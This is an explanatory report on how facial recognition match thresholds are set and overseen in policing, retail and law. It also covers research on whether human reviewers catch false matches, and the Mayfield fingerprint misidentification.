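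An agency can check matches in the middle zone further, for example by having a trained examiner compare the images or by searching with a better photograph. *Decision-theoretic reflections on processing a fingermark* (Bozza, 2013) describes how to decide when such work is worthwhile by comparing the expected value of the information with the cost of obtaining it. Suppose a check costs C_K and always gives the right answer, while a false match costs C_F and a miss costs C_M. If p is the probability that the match is correct, acting at once is best when p is above 1 − C_K / C_F, and dropping the match is best when p is below C_K / C_M. If a check costs a hundredth of a miss and a false match costs ten misses, the agency should act at once above 99.9%, drop the match below 1% and check everything between.

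The table applies this to the British operating points, with a prior of one half and the same costs. The agency acts at once on scores above 0.90, drops those below the lower threshold and checks the rest. The last three columns give the expected cost of 1,000 searches if the check wrongly confirms none, 1% or 10% of strangers and never rejects the right person. The best single threshold, 0.85, has an expected cost of 23.

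| Lower threshold | Checks per 1,000 searches | Cost if checks confirm no strangers | Cost if checks confirm 1% of strangers | Cost if checks confirm 10% of strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 29 | 13.3 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| 0.80 | 49 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 19.0 |
| 0.75 | 104 | 3.5 | 10.1 | 69.0 |
| 0.70 | 203 | 3.0 | 19.3 | 166 |

With perfect checks, the lowest threshold is best and cuts the cost from 23 to 3. If checks wrongly confirm 1% of strangers, the best lower threshold is 0.80, and at 10% it is 0.85. A low threshold with a poor check is much worse than no middle zone, because it sends many strangers to a check that confirms some of them. An agency should therefore measure how often its checks confirm strangers before lowering the threshold.

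## Who sets the threshold in practice?

The cost rule assumes a single decision-maker who knows the prior, the costs of the two errors and the software's error rates. In practice, a vendor ships the software with a default threshold, the buyer configures it, an officer or shop manager may change it when using the software, and a regulator or legislature may set a limit. The vendor knows how its scores behave, but not how large the gallery will be or what customers will do with a match. The people who act on a match may never have seen an error rate, although they know what a match can lead to.

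### The vendor's default

Amazon's cloud service Rekognition searches a gallery of faces supplied by the customer. By default it returns every face with a similarity of at least 80%, but the customer can change this threshold. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used the default to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. Rekognition matched 28 members to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that 80% was fine for recognising hot dogs or chairs but that police should use 99%. Amazon reported no false matches when it ran its own test at 99% against a gallery about 30 times larger.

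The 80% is a score, not a probability. False matches for 28 of 535 people give an FPIR of 5.2%. If the service compares the probe with each record separately, the binomial formula gives an FMR of about one in 470,000 at that setting. That is strict enough for a gallery of a few hundred people. With 12 million records, the same setting would return about 26 false matches per non-mated search, so no single default can suit both customers.

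Customers don't have to follow a vendor's advice either. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer of Amazon's Rekognition, told reporters in 2019 that it used no threshold, so Amazon's recommended 99% had no effect there. Searching without a threshold can be legitimate in an investigation if a person reviews every candidate. Amazon suspended police use of the service in 2020.

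### The Police National Database

In Britain, police chiefs collectively decided the threshold for the Cognitec algorithm that searches the Police National Database. The Home Office bought the algorithm and provides the database jointly with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), through which forces coordinate policy. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* calls the Home Office the "provider" of the system and the forces its "users". The users have to assure themselves that they meet the Public Sector Equality Duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups. Each force therefore answers for the effects of a threshold that it did not choose alone.

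Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office upgraded the search algorithm in 2021 and tested it the following year. The upgraded algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches, but false positives were more common for women than for men, and performance varied between racial groups. The Home Office commissioned independent tests from the National Physical Laboratory in the winter of 2023, while it was working to increase the number of searches significantly.

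In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the following month the NPCC reversed the change.

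NPCC documents record the forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The Home Office has added that matches are intelligence and not evidence, that a trained operator and then an investigating officer check every candidate, and that these safeguards were in place before the laboratory's report. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. Decision theory gives the police case some support, because each false match does little harm if reviewers discard nearly all of them. On the laboratory's figures, a threshold of 0.80 had the lowest expected cost when a false match was a tenth as bad as a miss.

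Critics answered that nobody had shown the safeguards to work. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that wrong matches also divert police resources. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* quotes the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, as saying that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

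The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show who was right, because these percentages count every search that returned somebody, whether or not it was the right person. The table shows what the forces lost if the figures describe the software's output before anyone reviewed it and the higher threshold returned no strangers. It does this under two assumptions about the quality of police images. The first uses the laboratory's TPIRs at 0.90 and 0.80. The second uses the results for blurred photographs from Pangelinan and colleagues' experiment with other software, where a strict threshold accepted 33% of mated searches and a looser one 91%.

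| Quality of police images | Searches that are mated | Correct results lost per 100 searches | Strangers-only results removed per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the laboratory's | 15% | 1 | 41 |
| Blurred | 42% | 25 | 17 |

The higher threshold would have removed almost only false leads if the probe images were sharp, but if they were blurred, most of the results it removed would have been correct and the forces would have had good reason to complain. Police probe images probably include both kinds. The NPCC could have settled the question by sampling the searches that returned candidates only at the lower threshold and counting how many of those candidates investigators had confirmed by other means. Neither side has cited such a check.

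The Home Office published the laboratory's later test on 4 December 2025, the day it opened a consultation on new legislation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing" because the regulator had been in regular contact with the department and the police. Days later, Wilding and Boffey revealed that police chiefs had raised the threshold and then lowered it again. Liberty (2025), a civil liberties group, called it deeply troubling that police had kept using a system they knew was biased.

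The Home Office and the NPCC refused to say which threshold was in use. The Home Office did say that, at the police setting, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, so the police setting was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

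### What changed in 2026

The Home Office's remedy is the replacement algorithm from Idemia, which can run at thresholds where the laboratory found no significant differences between groups. In December 2025 the department expected to test it operationally early in 2026 and have it in use that year. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gave the start of forces' rollout as "from next year", which is more than two years after chiefs learned of the bias.

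The department had also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine whether the manual safeguards worked, and the findings came out in November 2026. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a vendor of face comparison software, police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough checks, and forces did not always record their use of the system.

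Those findings weaken the police argument for a low threshold, which depends on good checks, and the argument that it has caused no harm, which depends on good records. The 74% is also higher than the 56% of 2024. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, but 291,341 searches a year is about 24,300 a month, close to the Home Office's figure of 25,000 for the national database. Unless about three-quarters of the probes show people whom police have previously photographed in custody, some of those searches returned only photographs of other people.

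### Live cameras

For live face recognition, each force chooses its own threshold, and not all forces use the same algorithm.

| Force | Algorithm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | NEC | 0.64 since July 2024; at least 0.60 before |
| South Wales Police | NEC | 0.64 |
| Essex Police | Corsight | 0.55 since August 2024 |
| Suffolk Police | Corsight | 0.55 |

The 0.64 threshold comes from the 2022 street test of the NEC software. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, the laboratory found no false positives at 0.64 or above, even with a watchlist of about 178,000 images, and eight between 0.60 and 0.62. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told MPs that the test was only "a snapshot of a single version of a single system". The laboratory recommends 0.64 and the Home Office has adopted it, but no law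 requires police forces to use it.

Corsight and NEC score matches on different scales, so a threshold of 0.55 on Corsight's software (which Corsight writes as 55) can't be compared directly with 0.64 on NEC's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same volunteers and street video as the earlier NEC test, so the results can be compared. The FPIRs below are for a watchlist of 10,000. The Corsight rate is scaled down from the laboratory's figure of one in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000.

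| Software and threshold | TPIR | FPIR, watchlist of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NEC at 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% |
| Corsight at 0.55 | 89% | about 0.01% |
| NEC at 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% |
| NEC at 0.64 | 79% | under 0.004% |

A force that copied Essex's 0.55 threshold from Corsight's software to NEC's would get at least six times as many false alerts as Essex. Essex's setting behaves more like 0.60 on NEC's scale, so it is looser than London's, though the gap is smaller than a direct comparison of the two thresholds would imply. The estimate is rough, because only three volunteers set off false alerts on Corsight's software at 0.55, and none did at 0.61 or above.

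Essex Police itself mixed up the two scales. In its published assessment, the force committed to setting the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false positives even across groups, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the tests of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The force paused its deployments to work with Corsight on the software and on its own procedures after two bias studies it had commissioned gave conflicting results. A briefing by Parliament's science office, POST, also contains a mix-up, attributing the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 results to a threshold of 0.6, although the force reports that it had moved to 0.64 by then.

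### Lowering the threshold on the day

South Wales Police allows a lower threshold only "with a full rationale" in the application to deploy. Suffolk leaves the decision to the officer who authorises the deployment. According to PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*, Suffolk gives the example of a search for suspects immediately after a terrorist attack, when the continuing danger to the public might justify a threshold below 0.55.

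The cost rule supports part of that reasoning. After an attack, a miss could lead to deaths, which lowers the best threshold. But the prior is very low when only a handful of suspects are in a large crowd, which raises the threshold. The laboratory's test gives another reason for caution, because false positives on Corsight's software differed significantly between groups at a threshold of 0.50 with a watchlist of 18,000. The FPIR for the worst-affected group exceeded one in 1,000.

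Shortening the watchlist would be a better response. Cutting it from 10,000 people to five suspects would reduce false alerts about 2,000-fold at the same threshold. The force could then lower the threshold considerably and still stop fewer innocent people than on an ordinary day. The quoted part of Suffolk's policy covers only the threshold.

The length of the list also changes between deployments while the threshold stays the same. The British government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists two operations at the port of Holyhead, both at a threshold of 0.64. One used a watchlist of 1,942 and the other 4,867, so the second had about 2.5 times the expected FPIR. Neither produced an alert. Publishing the threshold and the list length together, as this table does, lets an outsider work out the risk.

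Nobody collects those figures nationally. A Home Office source told PoliticsHome that the department keeps no record of forces' settings, because the forces publish them on their own websites. The College of Policing, which writes national guidance, suggests an FPIR below one in 1,000 in most operations. Every setting in the table above easily meets that standard. The standard is weak for a street camera, because at that rate most alerts are false if few people on the watchlist pass by.

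### Shops

Retailers set thresholds with even less outside scrutiny. The best documented failure is Rite Aid's. The American pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. In a 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had enrolled poor-quality images, and had not tracked how often alerts were wrong. Staff followed customers, accused them in front of others or called the police. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

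According to the complaint, a single gallery image set off more than 900 alerts over five days in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle, more than any shoplifter could have visited. Monitoring the number of alerts per image would have exposed the bad one on the first day, even if nobody knew the software's FMR. The FTC based its case on the company's failure to take reasonable precautions and did not say which threshold would have been acceptable.

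In New Zealand, the supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island ran a facial recognition trial in 25 stores in 2024, monitored by the Privacy Commissioner. It raised its threshold from 90% to 92.5% after staff misidentified customers. The cameras processed about 226 million faces, counting repeat scans, and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. The 31% they did not confirm would include false matches and cases where they could not be sure. The new threshold is not a guide for shops that use different software.

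British shops have no comparable public trial. Fraser Sampson of Facewatch told Biometric Update that the company sends retailers more than 500,000 alerts a year and that shop staff decide how to respond to each one under their own policies. Big Brother Watch says it has heard from 21 people who were wrongly added to a shop's watchlist or wrongly matched to someone on it. These numbers don't give an error rate, because most people who are wrongly flagged will never contact a campaign group.

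### Whether any law fixes a number

British law sets no threshold and no maximum error rate for face recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) describes the existing rules as a patchwork of common law, data protection, equality and human rights law. It says a resident of Croydon would have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and the local force's own documents to understand why police may scan faces on the high street. At least five bodies share oversight, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

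In its response to the consultation on facial recognition, the government promises a single watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, a statutory code of practice for police and a separate code for businesses. Police technology will also have to pass independent tests for bias. The published plans do not give a figure for the threshold. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the proposals in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how national technical standards would emerge and who would judge whether a given use works well enough. He had seen police forces run live deployments differently. When he wrote, the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, had not reached Parliament.

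The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides responsibility more clearly. The provider of a high-risk system, a category that includes most remote facial identification systems, must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The Act specifies no threshold or error rate. The organisation that deploys the system must follow the instructions, so a minimum threshold stated there would be close to a legal requirement. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities where the requirement would be disproportionate. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

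Some American states have put numbers into law, but not thresholds. Washington's 2020 statute requires a government agency to publish its software's rate of false matches and to explain how it will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%. The 1% figure means little without a denominator. An FPIR of 1% is one false alert in 100 non-mated searches, whereas an FMR of 1% would return about 10,000 strangers per search of a gallery of a million.

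Virginia's 2022 law allows police to use only algorithms that have reached at least 98% true positives in a relevant NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. It sets no limit on false positives. Any algorithm can raise its true positive rate by lowering its threshold, so an agency that applied the 98% floor to its own settings could meet it by accepting more false positives. The British software would fail a 98% floor at thresholds of 0.90 and 0.85 and pass it at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, where between 2.7% and 32.6% of non-mated searches in the laboratory's test returned a false match. Several states also restrict arrests based on a match alone, which limits the harm from false matches but not their number.

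Writing a threshold into law would be a mistake, because a vendor's next software update could change the error rate that the threshold produces. Legislators could instead cap the FPIR at a stated gallery size, both on average and for the worst-affected group, and require a test on images like those the agency uses. Each agency would then have to set its threshold to meet the cap, and reset it whenever the software or the gallery changed. Under such a rule, the NPCC could still have argued for more leads in October 2024, but it would have had to make its case to someone outside the police.

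## Does human review catch the false matches?

Police defend a low threshold, or none at all, by saying that a trained person checks every candidate before anyone acts on a match. According to *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology*, Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 also requires a human to check any identification decision that an algorithm makes. This safeguard works only if reviewers reject nearly all the strangers they see. If they confirm one stranger in ten, as in the worked example with the British software, a low threshold with review can be worse than a higher one without it.

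### Choosing from a candidate list

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested Australian passport staff on a task from their daily work. An earlier version of the Cognitec software that British police use searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight strangers who looked most similar to each applicant. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with the applicant's own previous passport photograph, which for adults was almost ten years old. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not in the list.

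| Group | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Passport officers, who checked about 60 lists a day at work, did no better than untrained people. Years in the job made no difference, although individual staff ranged from 20% to 85% correct. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%.

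The specialists' advantage lay mostly in avoiding wrong picks. When the applicant was absent, they picked a stranger 25 percentage points less often than the ordinary officers did, so the ordinary officers must have picked one in at least a quarter of those lists. With reviewers like the ordinary officers, and the same costs as in the worked example, reviewing every score between 0.80 and 0.90 would cost about 39 units per 1,000 searches, compared with 23 for a single threshold of 0.85 and no review. This comparison is rough because the experiment used old photographs, a short time limit and lists with no threshold.

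The applicant also appeared far more often in the test lists than in real ones. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. Reviewers who almost never see a true match probably become quicker to reject everyone, which would reduce wrong picks and increase missed frauds. So the experiment doesn't give the error rate of a working passport office, which nobody has published.

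Officers also make mistakes when the person is standing in front of them. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers comparing a photo card with the person presenting it accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. An officer responding to a street camera alert faces a similar task.

Longer candidate lists make human review less accurate. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested novices and experienced reviewers on lists of different lengths. According to Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, the lists held 10, 50 or 100 images and the experienced reviewers were Australian government face examiners. With 100 images, both groups picked the wrong person more often, found the right person less often and were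 less confident. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and reviewers who had searched the list without success resorted to guessing.

With good software and a clear probe, a longer candidate list adds almost no chance of finding the culprit, because the right person nearly always ranks first and the other candidates are strangers. Longer lists can help with poor probes, where the right person may rank lower, but reviewers also find those probes the hardest to compare. Michigan police reviewed 243 candidates in a search that ended in a wrongful arrest.

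A more accurate face matcher can make the reviewer's task harder, because the strangers it returns look more like the probe. Eden Clothier and colleagues (2024), whose study Argueta and colleagues summarise, compared candidate lists from older and newer matchers. Examiners using the newer matchers' lists found the right person less often and rejected fewer of the lists in which that person was absent. When an agency upgrades its software, fewer strangers should score above the threshold, but reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of those who do.

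### Do ranks and scores sway the reviewer?

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, ran the most realistic test, using fingerprints. They sent candidate lists to 23 working examiners, who thought the lists were ordinary casework. Each examiner compared 160 crime-scene marks of medium or low quality with lists of 10 or 20 prints. Together they made 55,200 comparisons. The matching print was at the top of some lists, lower down in others, and missing from about half.

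The examiners made 49 false identifications, which were concentrated among the prints ranked first or second. In the 20-print lists that contained the right print, all four false identifications were of prints in those two positions, and the right print was ranked lower. Examiners also spent longer on the print ranked first. When they worked fast, they were more likely to miss the right print if it was not ranked first. Changing the scores had no such effect.

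Dror and Wertheim set aside 37 of the 49 false matches as possible clerical errors, because the examiner had named two prints from the same list. The remaining 12 are 0.02% of all comparisons, but about one in 300 lists. The rate per list is the one that matters to someone whose print comes up in a search. Fingerprint examiners therefore seem far more reliable than face reviewers at rejecting false candidates. But the database held only about 3,000 people, and Dror and Wertheim warn that it may have contained very few look-alike prints. Because these examiners were cautious, they also wrongly excluded or could not decide on more than a quarter of the matching prints.

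In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 members of the public to compare a picture of a criminal's face with those of three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the candidates were randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the criminal, but picked all three about equally often. In another task, each candidate was randomly assigned a biographical detail. Of those who picked someone, 51% picked the candidate said to have past convictions for similar crimes, and 23% picked the one said to have served in the military.

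The two tasks used different faces, so they don't show that a criminal record sways people more than a score does. The rate of wrong picks is more worrying, since 74% of participants named an innocent man in the task with scores and 57% did in the task with biographies. The participants were untrained, but the candidates were also not close likenesses. Only one of the six had an average similarity rating above the middle of the scale.

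Experiments with single pairs of faces have had similar results. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard and colleagues, 2020), participants judged two faces to be more alike when an algorithm had declared a match. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people the decisions of a simulated face recognition system. This improved their accuracy, but they were still less accurate than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people otherwise judged correctly more than 89% of the time, and they overruled many of its correct decisions.

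Hiding the score and showing reviewers only the algorithm's decision doesn't help much. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) found that participants were equally accurate whether or not they saw the score.

### The best examiners, alone and with an algorithm

Trained forensic examiners are much better than these results for ordinary staff suggest. In 2018 NIST and three universities tested them on pairs of photographs chosen to be difficult. The examiners outperformed the other groups on average, but individual accuracy ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 100%, according to the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2018). The most advanced algorithm matched the best people. When the researchers combined one examiner's answers with that algorithm's, the combined answers were all correct, according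 to Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018).

The examiners judged each pair without knowing the algorithm's answer, and the researchers merged the two sets of answers afterwards. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, point out that people who review a search see the algorithm's answer before giving their own. The result therefore doesn't show how well a human and an algorithm work together on a search, though agencies often take it as proof that they make a good team.

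The pairs also didn't come from a search. According to *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, a person and an algorithm can correct each other if they get different pairs wrong, and merged answers probably succeeded largely because people found matches that the algorithm had missed. An algorithm may miss a match because of a mask, an injury or a bad picture, and a reviewer can see the cause and allow for it. But a false positive at a strict threshold usually involves two people who look alike, so the reviewer is likely to be fooled too.

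### An experiment with police line-ups

After a reviewer chooses a candidate, police in the United States often put that person's photograph in a line-up for a witness. Argueta and colleagues tested whether this apparent further check becomes less reliable as the searched gallery grows.

In one experiment, 104 students viewed police mugshots of Black men, eight of whom served as culprits. Each student studied one photograph of a culprit, then sorted eight more into pictures of the same man and pictures of others, and had to sort them correctly before continuing. After a minute's break, the student saw six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. Five were fillers, people the police would know to be innocent. The sixth was either the culprit or an innocent look-alike. The look-alike was the top result when a face algorithm searched a gallery without the culprit in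 it. The gallery held 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images, and the fillers for each culprit stayed the same.

| Sixth photograph | Chose that photograph | Chose a filler | Chose nobody | Mean confidence of those who chose (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Look-alike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Look-alike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
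| Look-alike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

Participants chose the look-alike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the look-alikes from the other two. They correctly rejected the whole line-up in only 37.5% of cases with the largest gallery, compared with nearly 60% with the smaller ones. With a gallery of 500, they chose the look-alike only slightly more often than an average filler, who drew about 6% of choices, but with a gallery of 24,000 they chose the look-alike 2.4 times as often as an average filler. The algorithm's average similarity score between culprit and look-alike also rose, from 0.18 in the smallest gallery to 0.41 in the largest.

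The paper concludes that people become more confident in wrong choices as the gallery grows, but its evidence only partly supports this. People who chose somebody from line-ups drawn from 24,000 images were more confident than those who chose from line-ups drawn from 5,000, but the difference between the 24,000-image and 500-image groups could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the choices behind the 6.2 confidence figure were of fillers, so it doesn't measure how sure people were about the look-alike.

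The 20.2% rate comes from 21 choices in 104 line-ups. The participants were students, all the faces were of Black men, and the largest gallery came from a later release of the photograph collection than the other two. The results for 500 and 5,000 images were almost the same, so the rate jumped only at the largest gallery, and the experiment can't show how it would grow beyond that size. Real galleries are much bigger. One search that led to a wrongful arrest covered about 49 million photographs, though only some showed people of the same sex and race as the probe.

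Participants had also studied the culprit's face at leisure a few minutes earlier. A real witness may have seen it for only a few seconds, weeks before, and would probably do worse. In police work an examiner normally picks from the top candidates, whereas the experiment used only the top-ranked one. Argueta and colleagues doubt that this difference would change the result, because all the top candidates look more like the probe as the gallery grows. The experiments on candidate lists support this view, at least for reviewers without specialist training.

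### Why a second look is not independent evidence

If the culprit is not in the gallery, a search returns the innocent person it scores as most similar. When a reviewer, and then a witness, is asked whether that person looks like the culprit, they are judging the same resemblance that the search selected for.

The likelihood ratio of a reviewer's "yes" is the share of right people the reviewer confirms divided by the share of strangers the reviewer confirms. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of right people and 1% of strangers picked at random, which gives a ratio of 90. If the same reviewer confirms 25% of the strangers a search ranks first, the ratio for a search result is only 3.6. An investigator who uses 90 for a search result counts the resemblance twice, because the search already selected people who resemble the target.

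The same calculation can be done with measured figures from the line-up experiment. Participants chose the culprit in 54.9% of the line-ups that included him and the look-alike from 500 images in 8.2%, so a choice multiplied the odds that the suspect was the culprit by 6.7. For the look-alike from 24,000 images, the factor was 2.7. If half of all suspects were culprits, a witness's choice would raise the probability of guilt to 87% with the smaller database and 73% with the larger. If only one suspect in ten was the culprit, the probability with the larger database would be 23%, so about three in four of the suspects chosen would be innocent.

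People and algorithms judge faces differently. Participants at Notre Dame relied heavily on hairstyle and sometimes rejected a genuine picture of the culprit because his hair had changed. A reviewer who notices a scar or an ear that can't belong to the same person adds information the score may have missed. But most people go by general resemblance, which adds very little.

Evidence other than facial resemblance doesn't have this problem. A phone's location, a fingerprint at the scene or a record that the person was in prison that day does not depend on how closely two faces match. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a line-up unless other evidence also supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime.

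### Conditions under which review helps

Review is worthwhile when the reviewer is skilled. In White and colleagues' test, specialists were 21 percentage points more accurate than ordinary officers. Hahn, Tang and colleagues found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that people with exceptional natural ability also outperform the general population. White and colleagues found that length of service did not predict accuracy, so they recommend choosing staff by testing them on the task. Such testing costs little and would have excluded the officers who scored 20%.

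The design of the review task also affects how well reviewers catch false matches. Stewart and Kukucka propose removing the candidates' biographies, hiding the scores, shuffling the order and having a second person check the result without knowing the first person's answer. The fingerprint results support shuffling. The drawback of hiding the scores is that a low score is often the only sign that the person isn't in the gallery. An agency that hides them should therefore apply a threshold first, so that reviewers never see the weakest candidates. Shuffling and hiding scores make the reviewer's judgement less dependent on the algorithm's output, but the candidates will still be the gallery's closest look-alikes.

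Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding faces of people who can't be guilty, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime. If a reviewer picks one, the agency knows the reviewer was wrong, and counting such picks would estimate how often its reviewers confirm strangers. The added faces would have to come from a search as large as the real one, or they would be too easy to reject. The agency could then use its reviewers' estimated error rate to work out how low to set the threshold.

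## What have fingerprint and DNA searches taught about matches found by searching?

Police searched databases of fingerprints and DNA profiles long before face recognition was accurate enough to rely on. Some of their false matches are unusually well understood because a better test or the discovery of the true source later proved them wrong.

### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations. The bag had two usable fingerprints on it, and the police sent images of them to the FBI. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later reconstructed what the FBI did with one of the prints (*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*, 2006).

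Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven points on the print where a ridge ended or split in two. A computer then searched for similar arrangements in databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people, or about 470 million fingers. It returned up to 20 unnamed candidates from each database, however weak the resemblance. The left index finger of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth on the list from the criminal file. His prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager for burglary, though he was not convicted.

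Green decided that the print was Mayfield's and stopped checking the other candidates, as was usual in the laboratory. He charted 15 points of agreement. Michael Wieners, the head of his unit, looked at the images and agreed. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who was on contract to the laboratory, verified the match on 19 March, knowing that Green had already declared it. The upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield's finger and gave Wieners "heartburn from the get-go". Green attributed that part to a separate touch. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but said they had too little time to reach a conclusion.

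The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case, but they found nothing to link him to the bombing and no record that he had left the country. A sworn statement to the court suggested that he might have travelled under a false name. When the Inspector General asked officials what evidence they had for false travel documents when they first drafted that claim, they could point only to the fingerprint match.

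On 13 April, Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. The FBI repeated two days later that it was "absolutely confident" and sent an examiner to Madrid to argue its case. Agents worried that the press was about to expose the investigation, so on 6 May they arrested Mayfield as a material witness, a status that lets a court detain someone whose testimony it may otherwise lose. The sworn statement supporting the arrest described the match as a "100% identification".

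The court then appointed Kenneth Moses, an outside expert chosen by Mayfield's lawyers, to check the FBI's work. On 19 May he testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose right middle finger matched it at 14 points. Daoud's thumb also matched the other print on the bag. The judge released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, after two weeks in jail, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

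### How four examiners made the same mistake

The Inspector General put much of the blame on a close resemblance between the two men's fingers. Other FBI examiners later used ten of Green's 15 points to identify Daoud. These ten lay in similar positions on both fingers, with the same number of ridges between them. No published example had more than eight or nine such points on prints from different people, and some of those examples came from prints that researchers had cropped to hide the differences. Moses said he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing eight.

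Experience was a poor guide here, because a very large search can routinely turn up a resemblance that an examiner might never see in a career. If only one finger in 100 million agreed this closely with the Madrid print, the FBI's databases would have held about five of them. The same N × FMR calculation applies to face searches. The computer is designed to put such fingers at the top of the list, and because Daoud was not in the databases, the list contained only other people.

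Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who spent 14 years on the board that investigated complaints against certified examiners, told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 false identifications in that time. All but one involved a candidate from a computer search. That pattern is hard to explain if searches carry no extra risk, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody counted the correct identifications made with and without a search.

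Green also let Mayfield's print influence how he read the Madrid print. After seeing Mayfield's print, he reinterpreted five of the seven points he had marked, changing the type of four and moving the other by one ridge. Each change brought the Madrid print closer to Mayfield's. Comparison with Daoud's finger later showed that Green's first reading had been right for four of the five. Green also added five points that had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. The number of agreeing points rose from 10 to 15 partly because he already believed that the prints matched.

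A rule requiring a minimum number of points would not have prevented this. Spain required 12, and Green had 15. The FBI required a supervisor's written approval for any match based on fewer than 12, and the extra points put Green's match above that limit too.

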